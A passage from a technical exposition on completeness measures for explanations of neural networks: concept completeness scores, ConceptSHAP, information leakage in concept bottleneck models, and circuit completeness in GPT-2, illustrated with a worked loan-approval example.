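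The dot product of a part's activations with a concept vector is large when the part resembles the concept. Yeh and colleagues set dot products below a threshold β to 0, then scale the rest so that their squares add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.2 and a part has dot products of 1.2, 0.1 and 1.6 with three concepts. The threshold changes the 0.1 to 0, and scaling then gives 0.6, 0 and 0.8. The concept scores of the whole input, written v(x), are the scores of all its parts in order.

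A decoder g then takes the concept scores and returns a full set of activations, which h classifies as usual. Let A_g be the highest accuracy that any decoder achieves in this way, A_f the accuracy of the original model, and a the accuracy of random prediction. The completeness score is

η = (A_g − a) / (A_f − a), where A_g = sup over g of Pr( h(g(v(x))) predicts y )

Here y is the true label, and a tester estimates the accuracies on validation data. A score of 1 means that predictions from the concept scores are as accurate as the model's own, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. Nobody can search every possible function g, so Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units as the decoder. A better decoder might therefore raise the reported score.

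### Why train g and keep h?

The decoder replaces the rule for filling in deleted features, which strongly affected ERASER's sufficiency scores. The method in the 2019 preprint had no decoder. It projected the activations onto the span of the concept vectors, which removes everything perpendicular to them, and ran h on the result. For the loan model, projecting onto income sets the guarantor and collateral to 0, so the lender refuses everyone and income scores 0. A trained decoder can instead turn "income verified" into the applicant (1,1,1) and "not verified" into (0,0,0). The lender's rule then gives the right verdict for seven of the eight possible applicants.

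The preprint also had a second score, which measured how much the outputs still varied after removing the concepts. Without income every output is 0, so nothing varies and income gets a perfect 1, even though it gets 0 on the first score, which keeps the concepts. The two scores also disagreed in one of the preprint's experiments, on computer-generated images of shapes. Yeh and colleagues found concepts by maximising the second score. These concepts reached 1.0 on that score and 0.0 on the first, although they matched the shapes that determined the labels with an average accuracy of 0.94.

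The score is computed with h fixed because it is meant to describe a particular model. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues point out that if Φ and h are replaced with identity functions, the score measures how well the concepts predict the labels in a dataset, regardless of any model. But fixing h ties the score to the model only loosely. An unrestricted decoder could predict the class from the concept scores and return any activations that h assigns to that class. The review describes A_g as the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only the concept scores. So as long as h can produce every class, h affects the score only because real decoders have limited size and training.

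Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, let h vary as well and compare its predictions with the model's outputs instead of the true labels. Their "model completeness error" is the smallest root-mean-square difference from f(x) that any function of the concept scores can achieve. For income in the loan model, the best function returns 0 without verified income and 3/4 with it, for an error of about 0.31. The lender's rule can return only 0 or 1, so with h fixed the smallest error is about 0.35. Fixing h made little difference in tests on a ResNet-50 image classifier. Kůr and colleagues found concepts in five ways and then trained new functions to replace the decoder and h, which reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent.

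### Scores for XOR and for the loan model

Completeness can jump from 0 to 1 when a single concept is added. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model returns 1 when an odd number of its m yes/no features are "yes" (the XOR function). Each feature is "yes" with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and each is also a concept. All m concepts together have a score of 1. If any one is left out, the count is equally likely to be odd or even whatever the values of the others, so the best possible accuracy is 1/2 and the score is 0.

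Yeh and colleagues advise users to look for more concepts when the score is low. This advice is correct in the XOR example but hard to follow, because users who add concepts one at a time see no improvement until they add the last one.

The loan model is less extreme. Its scores are already 0 or 1, so we can ignore the threshold and the scaling. We take the lender's own decision as the true label, so A_f = 1. Guessing refusal is always right when income is unverified, and the better guess when it is verified is approval, which is wrong only for (1,0,0). Income therefore recovers 7/8 of the outputs.

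The score also depends on which accuracy we count as chance. Five of the eight applicants are refused, so always guessing "refused" is right 5/8 of the time, while guessing by coin flip is right half the time.

| Concepts | Best accuracy | η with chance at 5/8 | η with chance at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Income | 7/8 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Guarantor | 5/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Income and guarantor | 7/8 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
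| Guarantor and collateral | 5/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the baseline is the accuracy of a coin flip, an empty set of concepts is already one-quarter complete. The choice of baseline makes no difference when the classes are equally common, but loan approvals and rejections rarely are.

Adding the guarantor to income leaves the score at 2/3, although these two features guarantee the approval of (1,1,1). Among applicants with an income value of 1, having a guarantor makes approval certain. Not having one lowers the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2, so a guess is right half the time. The gain in accuracy for the first group cancels out the loss for the second.

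### A formula for one yes/no concept

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, prove that in the simplest case nobody has to train a decoder. Their theorem is about one yes/no concept c and a model f with two outputs, and writes all of these values as +1 or −1. It also replaces the true label with the model's own output. Feng and colleagues justify this with an example about loans: whether an applicant later repaid has no bearing on how her profession influenced the model's decision. The best accuracy is then

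A_g = 1/2 + 1/2 × [ |E(f | c = 1)| × Pr(c = 1) + |E(f | c = −1)| × Pr(c = −1) ]

where E(f | c = 1) is the average output over the inputs that have the concept. The proof is short. For each value of the concept, the best a decoder can do is guess the more common output. If the average output in a group is e, the more common output makes up (1 + |e|)/2 of the group, and the formula averages this over the two groups.

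Half of the loan applicants have a verified income, and three-quarters of those get approval, so their average output is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The other half all get a refusal, so their average is −1. The formula gives

1/2 + 1/2 × [ 1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 ] = 7/8

which agrees with the count in the table. For the guarantor, the averages are 0 and −1/2, and the result is 5/8.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the completeness score measures the sufficiency of a concept, while TCAV measures its necessity. The claim about sufficiency holds only in the statistical sense of the word. Because of the absolute values, a concept that guarantees refusal counts as much as one that guarantees approval, and a concept can score well because its absence is informative. For example, four of the seven correct guesses based on income are refusals of applicants who don't have that concept.

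The second half depends on a separate theorem about a modified TCAV score, which averages the slopes instead of counting the positive ones. This score is close to the concept's average presence among inputs of the class only under strict conditions. The explanation has to use the network's last layer, and the activations of every input in the class have to point in almost the same direction as the class's weights.

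### Dividing the score among concepts

Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP measures how much each concept contributes to the completeness score, using the Shapley value with concepts as the players and η as the value function. In the loan model with chance at 5/8, income adds 2/3 to the score when it comes first or second and 1 when it comes last, so its average over the six possible orders is 7/9. The guarantor and collateral each get 1/9, because each adds to the score only when it comes last, raising it from 2/3 to 1. These values differ from the attributions of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 because those attributions divide the approval of one applicant, while ConceptSHAP divides accuracy over all eight.

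As Yeh and colleagues state it, the efficiency axiom requires the concepts' values to add up to the completeness of the full set. This holds only if the empty set scores 0. With chance accuracy at 1/2, the values are 7/12, 1/12 and 1/12, which add up to 3/4 rather than 1 because the empty set scores 1/4.

ConceptSHAP can also be computed for a single class by counting only that class's examples in the numerator of η. A user can then see, for example, which concepts help most with recognising zebras. A concept's scores for the separate classes add up to its overall score.

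Other methods divide a single output among concepts, which is additive completeness with concepts in place of features. The "concept completeness relation" in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) is one example. Kůr and colleagues prove that three common rules for measuring a concept's contribution give identical results if the decoder and h together form a linear function plus a constant. One rule adds the concept to a baseline, another removes it from the full set, and the third multiplies its score by the output's slope. Under this condition, the contributions and the baseline output add up exactly to the output computed from the decoded activations. This sum can still differ from the original output, because the decoder may lose information.

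### Searching for complete concepts

A high completeness score doesn't make concepts intelligible. Suppose we replace the concepts "income" (x1) and "guarantor" (x2) with the directions x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. A decoder can recover the original features by adding and subtracting, so the score doesn't change, but few people would recognise x1 − x2 as a reason for a prediction.

Yeh and colleagues therefore search for concepts with two aims. They adjust the concept vectors and the decoder together to raise the average log-probability of the correct label, which stands in for accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful slope. To this they add a regulariser, a term that rewards concepts for being easy to interpret:

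R = λ₁ × (average similarity of each concept to its K nearest input parts) − λ₂ × (average similarity between different concepts)

Similarity here is a dot product. The first term favours concepts that strongly resemble a group of actual image patches or phrases, which a person can look at. The second makes the search less likely to find the same concept twice. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much completeness is given up for interpretability. Yeh and colleagues recommend the largest weights that still keep the completeness score high, usually above 0.95.

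Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way to summarise activations with a few directions. It chooses the m directions from which one can reconstruct the activations with the smallest squared error. Yeh and colleagues prove that these directions are also the most complete, with squared error in place of accuracy, if all of the following hold:

- h preserves distances, so that two sets of activations are exactly as far apart as the outputs they produce.
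- The model's output on every validation example is exactly right, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others.
- The input has only one part, and the concept scores are plain dot products.
- The decoder is linear.

The proof starts from the fact that PCA minimises the error in the activations. Since h preserves distances, PCA also minimises the error in the outputs. The outputs equal the labels, so PCA minimises the prediction error too.

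Yeh and colleagues call these assumptions "extremely stringent", and the first two are even stricter in combination. All zebra inputs must produce the same output, so if h preserves distances, they must also produce identical activations. The classification would then already be complete in the layers before h.

Without these assumptions, PCA can select concepts with low completeness because it ignores h. In the loan model, the three features vary equally and independently, so PCA ranks no direction above another. It could select the guarantor, with a completeness score of 0, as easily as income, with a score of 2/3.

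Kůr and colleagues show that if h never magnifies a difference in activations by more than a factor L, the error in the output is at most L times the reconstruction error. Perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees perfect completeness. In their tests on ResNet-50, the output error was only about a quarter of this limit at one layer and a tenth at another, mainly because most of the reconstruction error was in directions to which h is barely sensitive. A method that only reconstructs activations, such as PCA, can therefore use some of its concepts to capture differences that hardly affect the prediction.

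### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues first tested their search on images for which they knew the correct concepts. Each image contains some of 15 shapes in random colours and positions, and has 15 yes/no labels that depend only on the first five shapes. For example, one label is whether the third shape is present, and another is whether exactly one of the second and third shapes is present. A network learned the labels almost perfectly, so a complete set of concepts has to cover all five shapes.

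Yeh and colleagues then asked 20 graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning to identify the concepts that five methods had found. For each concept, a student looked at the ten image parts nearest to it and named the most common shape. Every method returned five concepts, and eight students judged each method. Students identified an average of 5.0 of the five shapes from the concepts found by Yeh and colleagues' search, compared with 3.875 for PCA and 3.0 for ACE. The other methods failed mostly because they found the same shape more than once, mixed two shapes in one concept or picked up shapes that didn't affect the labels.

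This is good evidence that ranking concepts one at a time can miss concepts that a search for completeness finds. It's also a favourable test for such a search, since every label depends only on neat, separable shapes.

The second experiment used Animals with Attributes, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The search started with 70 concepts and kept 53 after duplicates were removed. Many are easy to describe, such as grass, the face of a cat-like animal or a two-coloured, wolf-like face. Others show sand, sky or what looks like an asphalt road, which suggests that the network also uses the background. In this experiment, however, the researchers judged the concepts' meanings themselves, and 53 concepts for 50 animals is not a short summary. The preprint had used only eight concepts, which scored 0.99 on its projection measure, although Yeh and colleagues couldn't distinguish between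 two of them that both showed ripples.

The third experiment was on IMDB film reviews, which a network classified as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Four concepts reached a completeness score of 0.97. Since chance is 0.5, this means an accuracy of about

0.5 + 0.97 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.888

so the four concepts lost little more than one percentage point. The phrases nearest to the first two concepts are mostly negative, such as "wasting my time with a comment but this movie", and those nearest to the other two are mostly positive. The set is short and nearly complete, but a reader mainly learns that the network looks for praise and complaints.

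The ConceptSHAP values for these concepts are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. They should add up to 0.97 by the efficiency axiom, but they add up to 0.901. The reason may be that Yeh and colleagues estimated the values by regression instead of calculating them exactly. An empty set with a score above 0 would also cause such a gap, but that is unlikely here because positive and negative reviews are equally common.

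Other researchers have since used the score for concepts that people chose in advance. *CEBaB* (2022) uses a decoder of the original size and reports scores above 0.9 for every model it tests on restaurant reviews, with only four concepts: ambiance, food, service and noise. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) uses a decoder with 1,000 neurons, and for images of skin lesions it replaces accuracy with AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Two completeness scores may therefore differ because of the decoder or the performance measure, even if the concepts are equally informative.

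## What can a concept completeness score fail to show?

A completeness score compares the accuracy of predictions from the concepts with the network's accuracy, not which cases each gets right, so a high score does not show that the concepts recover nearly all of the network's decisions. Yeh and colleagues' four concepts for film reviews have a score of 0.97. The network was wrong about 10 per cent of the reviews, and predictions from the concepts were wrong about roughly 11.2 per cent. With those error rates, the two could agree on anywhere from 78.8 per cent of reviews, if their mistakes never coincide, to 98.8 per cent, if the concepts' mistakes include all of the network's.

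### Correct labels or the model's outputs?

This kind of disagreement can occur even with a perfect score. Suppose the correct label is still given by the lender's policy, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), but a trained model ignores collateral and approves only applicants with verified income and a guarantor. The model is wrong only about (1,0,1), so its accuracy is 7/8. The best prediction from income alone is to approve everyone with verified income, which is wrong only about (1,0,0) and so is also 7/8 accurate. Income therefore gets a completeness score of 1, even though the prediction from income differs from the model's for half of the applicants with verified income.

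In the score's defence, the gap must be small when both accuracies are high. If there are only two classes, two predictors that are each 99 per cent accurate disagree on at most 2 per cent of cases. The flaw is also easy to fix by replacing the true label with the model's output, as Feng and colleagues do. In the example, income then predicts the output correctly for 3/4 of applicants. Always guessing refusal does equally well, so the score drops from 1 to 0.

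### What accuracy leaves out

That 0 is also misleading, because a verified income raises the chance of approval by this model from 1/4 to 1/2. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because the best guess stays the same.

The original loan model has the same problem. Income alone and income with a guarantor both allow an accuracy of 7/8, although the second set is more informative. Entropy can tell them apart. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, it is

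H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Given only income, half of the applicants face certain refusal, and the rest have a 3/4 chance of approval, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The average is 0.41 bits. If we also know about the guarantor, only the quarter of applicants with income and no guarantor remain uncertain. For them the decision is a coin flip, so the average is 0.25 bits.

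| Concepts | Completeness score (chance at 5/8) | Uncertainty left, in bits | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Guarantor | 0 | 0.91 | 5% |
| Guarantor and collateral | 0 | 0.75 | 21% |
| Income | 2/3 | 0.41 | 57% |
| Income and guarantor | 2/3 | 0.25 | 74% |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Someone who only wants to reproduce the lender's decisions can reasonably prefer accuracy, because knowing the guarantor doesn't help with that unless they also know the collateral. Accuracy is also easier to estimate when concept scores are continuous. Entropy has limits too, since in the XOR example a full bit of uncertainty remains until the last concept is known.

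### Information that the model ignores

Suppose the layer under study also contains the payslip entry, which always matches verified income but which the later layers ignore. A payslip concept still scores 2/3, the same as income, because the decoder can use either equally well. Keeping the later layers fixed doesn't prevent this, since they only process what the decoder returns.

One could reply that the score only measures whether the concepts are enough to predict the label, not whether the model uses them, and that a payslip predicts the label as well as a verified income does. TCAV would catch this case, since a small step in the payslip direction never raises the output. A tester could also change the payslip entry in the activations and see that the verdict stays the same.

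Even a very small complete set can be unintelligible. The direction 4x1 + 2x2 + x3 gives the three approved applicants values of 5, 6 and 7, and everyone else at most 4. This direction is a complete set on its own, but it is no easier to interpret than x1 − x2. Yeh and colleagues rely on their regulariser, not on the score, to avoid such concepts.

### Completeness in concept bottleneck models

Researchers can get intelligible concepts by choosing them in advance. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, predicts a set of labelled concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts. For a photograph of a bird, it might predict black wings and medium size before it predicts the species. In what researchers call an intervention, a user who sees a wrong concept corrects it and lets the model predict the label again.

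Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines completeness for such models in terms of information. With Y for the label, X for the input and C for the true concepts, a set is complete if

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C) ≈ 0

Here H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known, and H(Y | X, C) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known too. A set of concepts is therefore complete when the input adds no further information about the label. In the original loan example, the input determines the label, so the second term is 0 and the bits in the table above are the values of I(Y; X | C). With noisy labels, the second term subtracts the uncertainty that no input could remove.

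Espinosa Zarlenga cites Yeh and colleagues for this idea, but the formula doesn't include a trained model. Income and guarantor determine every output of the model that ignores collateral, so their completeness score for that model is 1. They are still incomplete for the task, because the policy also depends on collateral, and they leave 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the correct label. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to completeness for the model. It looks for a "sufficient concept set", a small subset of concepts that preserves the full model's predictions.

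Labelled concepts don't guarantee that a model uses the right evidence for them. In an example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026), masking the parts of a bird that showed certain concepts raised the model's scores for several of those concepts. The model still named the right species, even though two of the four concept predictions shown were wrong.

### How can an incomplete set look sufficient?

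Most bottleneck models pass on a number for each concept, such as a probability, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a loan model has only the income concept. It gives income a score of 0.9 for the three applicants who should get approval, 0.6 for (1,0,0) and 0.1 for everyone without a verified income. If scores above 0.5 count as "verified", the concept is correct for all eight applicants. A label predictor that approves applicants with scores above 0.8 is also right for all eight, although income itself allows an accuracy of only 7/8. The predictor can do this because the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 encodes whether an applicant with a verified income also has a guarantor or collateral.

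This is leakage, where a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept's meaning. A feature selector can similarly signal a digit through the position of one pixel. Yeh and colleagues' score is also vulnerable to leakage because it uses continuous concept scores. With the scores above, a decoder could raise income's completeness from 2/3 to 1. Rounding the scores to yes or no before decoding would expose the difference.

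Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much extra information about the label a concept's learned score ĉ carries compared with the true concept c:

CTL = max( 0, [ I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y) ] / H(Y) )

In the loan example, the scores remove all uncertainty about the label and income itself removes 57 per cent, so the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is 0.43. A second measure, for interconcept leakage, compares how much information the learned scores contain about one another with how much the true concepts do.

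Leakage can be impossible to detect from ordinary accuracy. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of computer-generated shapes that both predicted every concept and every label correctly. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. The second model had learned to depend on information in its concept scores that the true values don't contain.

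To test the effect of missing concepts, they removed some from each of five datasets, for example one of three from a small table and 8 of 18 from a set of skin lesion images. Predictors trained on the true values of the remaining concepts reached accuracies of 66 to 84 per cent, compared with almost 100 per cent for the full sets. They then trained bottleneck models with weak, medium and strong pressure to predict the concepts correctly. The incomplete set led to more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Under weak pressure, label accuracy was about as high as with the complete set, so it did not reveal that concepts were missing.

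However, leakage doesn't prove that a concept set is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues also found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons where the concepts were complete but the label predictor was too simple to combine them properly.

### Forcing the concepts to mean only themselves

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which requires each concept's representation to predict the concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, the representation could hold the entire input. In Fisher's terms, the representation is a sufficient statistic for the concept but not a minimal one.

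They address this by penalizing I(Z; X | C), the information about the input that a concept's representation Z carries beyond the concept C. To test the penalty, they withheld some attributes that affect the label and measured how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the representations removed beyond what the concepts explained. The table compares ordinary bottleneck models with models trained under the strongest penalty.

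| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary | Hidden information, penalised | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

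The first two rows are the clearest evidence that leakage can make an incomplete set look sufficient. The ordinary models are almost never wrong, so the concepts seem to determine the label. Without the hidden information, accuracy falls to between a quarter and a third, although the models still predict every concept correctly. Two other kinds of model that predict the label from yes/no concept predictions also have accuracies between 24 and 30 per cent on these datasets.

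The other rows show much less. The penalty removed little of the hidden information from the CIFAR-10 models, and the uncertainty ranges for the bird results overlap. The measurements also depend on classifiers that Almudévar and colleagues trained to detect the hidden attributes, and a weak classifier would underestimate the hidden information.

### Complete and incomplete birds

CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, is now a standard dataset for studying incompleteness. Researchers usually keep 112 yes/no concepts in 28 groups, such as wing colour and size. In this version, each species has its own combination of concept labels, so the 112 concepts are complete by construction because the labels always identify the species. But every image of a species has the same labels, so a photograph can be labelled with a feature it doesn't show.

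For an incomplete version, researchers keep 7 of the 28 groups at random, which leaves 22 concepts. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare models on both versions and on a set of animal photographs with 85 or 9 concepts. These are the label accuracies without any corrections by users:

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
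|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor given the true concepts | 100.0% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Bottleneck with yes/no concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

A complete set of concepts doesn't guarantee an accurate model. The true concepts identify every bird, but the yes/no bottleneck gets only 69.6 per cent right because it first has to recognise the concepts in a photograph. With only 22 concepts, its accuracy falls by another 22 percentage points. Some of that loss may have causes other than the missing concepts, since the accuracy of the ordinary network, which uses no concepts, also falls by almost four points.

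The last two models avoid most of the loss by letting other information through. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. Marcou and colleagues' model adds 20 unlabelled "residual" variables and estimates how they vary with the concepts, so correcting a concept also updates the related residual variables. On the animals, its 91.8 per cent is far above the 76.2 per cent that a linear predictor gets from the nine true concepts. A more flexible predictor might do better than 76.2 per cent, but the gap suggests that much of the model's success comes from information outside the nine concepts.

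The residual variables can also make the concepts almost irrelevant. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 of them on the incomplete bird data without special training, a user could still see and edit the concepts, but correcting them hardly changed label accuracy. Training the model to predict the right label when all its concepts have their true values made corrections effective again.

### Is leakage a fault?

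Espinosa Zarlenga, who proposed a general version of that training, argues that some leakage is necessary. Complete concept sets are rare outside benchmarks, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. A model restricted to an incomplete set must be inaccurate, because it can get the missing information, I(Y; X | C), only from outside the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ that a correction changes and a residual part R, under two conditions. For concept i, they are

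I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, the other representations) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | the other concepts)

The first condition requires the residual parts to supply whatever the concepts lack. The second is meant to keep the concept's own information in the part that users can correct. For instance, a loan model could have one entry for income and a second, unlabelled entry for "guarantor or collateral", which together determine the label. If the model has misread someone's income, a user can correct the first entry without changing the second. This leakage seems as harmless as leakage can be, and it meets the first condition exactly. But the formula for the second condition is stricter than the idea behind it, and the example fits it poorly. The income entry removes 0.75 bits of uncertainty about the label when the second entry is known, but only 0.55 bits on its own.

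Espinosa Zarlenga tested corrections on both versions of the bird data. When users supplied true concepts in the 22-concept version, some leaky models improved at least as much as a model with minimal leakage, while others barely changed. With all 112 concepts, every leaky model improved, though some only slightly. So leakage doesn't always prevent useful corrections, and the failures are worse when the concept set is incomplete.

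One model had 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers, and was trained to predict well from true concepts. It identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for the model with minimal leakage, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. Both use a linear label predictor, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two minimal-leakage models that differed only in their random starting values (4.45). Without the training to predict well from true concepts, only 2.01 were the same.

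This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in a familiar way, but it doesn't show that they account for its predictions. Many small weights can together matter as much as a few large ones. The model is about 26 points more accurate than the one with minimal leakage, and most of that gain probably comes from the 500 unlabelled numbers.

If a set of concepts is incomplete and no further concepts are available, Parisini and colleagues instead advise researchers to conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based approach with that dataset. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover. If the model's score for tumour grade also encodes that information, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons that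 have nothing to do with grade. Almudévar and colleagues likewise say that their method's loss of accuracy shouldn't count against it.

They also disagree about what successful corrections prove. Espinosa Zarlenga treats them as a test of whether a model uses its concepts properly. Parisini and colleagues accept that bad results reveal leakage but deny that good results rule it out. A concept embedding model, for example, keeps one list of numbers for "concept present" and another for "concept absent", and a correction selects the list that matches the truth. If training has put more information about the label into the matching list, corrections will improve accuracy regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues found this in two of their five datasets. The objection seems to apply especially to models trained to do well when given true concepts, since the test also gives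 them true concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the charge "uninterpretable" is too vague to test, and that with an incomplete set even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The second claim conflates the two meanings of completeness. A loan model that uses only a yes/no income concept approves everyone with a verified income. That concept explains all the model's predictions, including the wrong approval of (1,0,0), but it can't explain the correct label. A leaky model can get all eight labels right, but then the user can no longer tell from "income verified" why one applicant was approved and another refused.

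Benign leakage is acceptable to someone who wants accurate predictions and a way to correct some mistakes, but it prevents someone who wants to work out the decision from the displayed concepts from doing so. Both would benefit from seeing the accuracy of a predictor trained on the true concepts alone, which Parisini and colleagues recommend training before building the full model. Its accuracy shows how well the named concepts support prediction without leakage.

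## When is an account of a model's internal parts complete?

A set of concepts can be enough to predict a model's output without showing which parts of the network produce it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to identify those parts. They treat a network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as neurons, and whose edges carry one component's output to the next. A circuit is a part of this graph, and it is complete if it contains every component that contributes to the behaviour it is meant to explain.

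To test a circuit, researchers run the network with all other components ablated, which means replacing their outputs with uninformative values. They don't delete these components because later ones need some input from them. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output for a different input. The choice of method can determine whether a circuit looks faithful. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a component that outputs the same non-zero number for every input in the task. A circuit without it will probably look very unfaithful under zero ablation but very faithful under resample ablation, which puts the same number back.

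### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. The model had to continue texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Let F(M) be the average difference for the whole model M, and F(C) the average when only circuit C is working. C∖K means C without the components in K. Their three criteria are:

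- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which K is empty. The other cases test whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the components in K are removed from both.

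The loan rule shows why this matters. Here, its three features are the components, approving (1,1,1) is the behaviour, and ablating a feature means setting it to 0. The proposed circuit is {x1, x2}.

| K | Circuit without K | Output | Model without K | Output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {x1, x2} | 1 | {x1, x2, x3} | 1 | 0 |
| {x1} | {x2} | 0 | {x2, x3} | 0 | 0 |
| {x2} | {x1} | 0 | {x1, x3} | 1 | 1 |
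| {x1, x2} | Nothing | 0 | {x3} | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful. It also passes a simpler test of completeness, because deleting the whole circuit from the model stops the behaviour. Only removing the guarantor by itself reveals that the circuit is incomplete, because collateral then takes over in the model but not in the circuit.

Adding collateral makes the circuit complete. The circuit also remains minimal by the definition above, even though removing the guarantor alone changes nothing. The definition allows the components in K to be removed first, and the guarantor matters once collateral has been removed.

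The completeness test is weaker than the idea behind it. Suppose the lender's network also had a component that added a point for a local postcode and another that subtracted the same point. A circuit that omitted both would pass for every K, even though both affect the calculation for every local applicant. This is because K contains only components of the circuit, so the test never removes just one of them. F is also an average, so a circuit that scores too high on half the sentences and too low on the rest can appear faithful.

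### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this information to turn the attention of three "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had not been doing this job, began to do it. The team added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as "backup name movers". They suspect the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but did not test this.

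These tests used mean ablation, with averages from sentences that mention three unrelated names. Averages from the original sentences would have kept too much information, such as the fact that a name is repeated. The loan example would have the same problem if the averages came only from applicants like (1,1,1), because every average would be 1 and ablation would change nothing.

The circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, achieving 87 per cent of the model's performance. It did less well on completeness. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole groups of similar heads, and subsets built by a greedy search to make the gap as large as possible. The gap stayed small for the random subsets and whole groups, but the greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit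 difference. Completeness requires a small gap for every subset K, so the circuit is incomplete. The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and without some heads that work against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing random subsets or whole groups of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. Choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would therefore favour the circuit that leaves out the backups. However, the greedy search found similarly bad subsets for both circuits, so adding the backups did not fully fix the incompleteness.

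All these results concern attention heads. The network also contains multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each word position separately, and Wang and colleagues left them running. The model can't do the task at all when every MLP after the first layer is ablated. So even a circuit that passed for every K would be complete only with respect to attention heads.

### Why do searches for circuits miss backups?

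*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes most incompleteness to OR gates. It describes a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate, each made up of several components that send their outputs to one receiver. An AND gate needs all its senders, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions.

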